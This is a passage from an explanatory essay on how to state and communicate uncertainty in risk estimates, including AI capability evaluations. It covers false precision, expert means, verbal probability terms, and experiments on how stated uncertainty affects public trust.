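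The National Academies panel also describes a case where a better estimate arrives after the decision. If the estimated earthquake hazard rises above the legal limit once a plant is running, strengthening the plant is very expensive, but if the estimate falls, the owner gains only modestly. So the owner has reason to build in a margin if the estimate is likely to change. A developer that publishes a model's weights is in a similar position, because it cannot recall them if a later test reveals a dangerous skill.

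#### False precision

A detailed breakdown can look more reliable than it is. In the invented example, the remaining variation is estimated at 34 but could be as low as 9 or as high as 96, so a pie chart with a slice of exactly 34 would give a false impression of accuracy. According to the National Intelligence University, critics say the same of confidence levels in intelligence reports.

A single total has the same problem because it depends on the same estimates, and it also hides which of them are weak. It is better to round the parts, give ranges for them, and separate only those that affect a choice. EFSA's rule that assessors need not quantify each source of uncertainty separately is sensible for the same reason.

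The National Academies panel suggests a simpler alternative to a full family of curves: showing the mean hazard according to each expert. Each mean already includes all of that expert's uncertainty, so it does not depend on how the expert divides that uncertainty between chance and lack of knowledge. Forecasters of AI progress could similarly list the mean date that each trend shape gives, as the reanalysis of METR's data did. Such a list shows readers how much the forecast depends on the choice of trend, without weighting the trends. But the panel warns that disagreement among today's experts is an imperfect guide to how estimates will change, because later evidence may show that all of them were wrong.

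### How readers take stated uncertainty

Readers can misunderstand even a careful report if it states probabilities in words. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* notes that readers translate words such as "likely" into a wide range of numbers, and criticises an IPCC summary for using the words without the numbers. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that readers may also interpret a term differently depending on how large the possible consequences are. An "unlikely" pandemic may sound more or less probable than an "unlikely" software fault, even if the writer means 10% in both cases.

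Many organisations fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, which reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People who saw a statement of uncertainty perceived the figures as less certain, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly. Trust fell mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words rather than numbers, which is a good reason to print a range instead of a vague caution.

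The experiments concerned facts such as immigration figures, so their results may not apply to forecasts of AI capabilities. They also measured trust more than understanding, and a reader can trust a range while misreading it. The experiment by Zhang, Heck and colleagues did test understanding, and its results support printing the range for the next model beside the range for the average.

The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles et al., 2019) distinguishes direct uncertainty about a number from indirect uncertainty about the quality of the evidence behind it. A 95% range expresses direct uncertainty, and a sentence such as "based on 25 models with one trial each" expresses indirect uncertainty. Such a sentence also avoids the problem with confidence levels, because readers can judge the evidence for themselves.

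Little is known about which format works best, and EFSA found the evidence limited overall when it prepared its advice on communicating uncertainty. Evaluators could easily test their own reports before publication. For the invented example, they could show people the three ranges and ask what share of new average-scoring models will have a trial score between 47% and 53%. The right answer is about 31%, so if most readers answered 95%, the table would need clearer labels.
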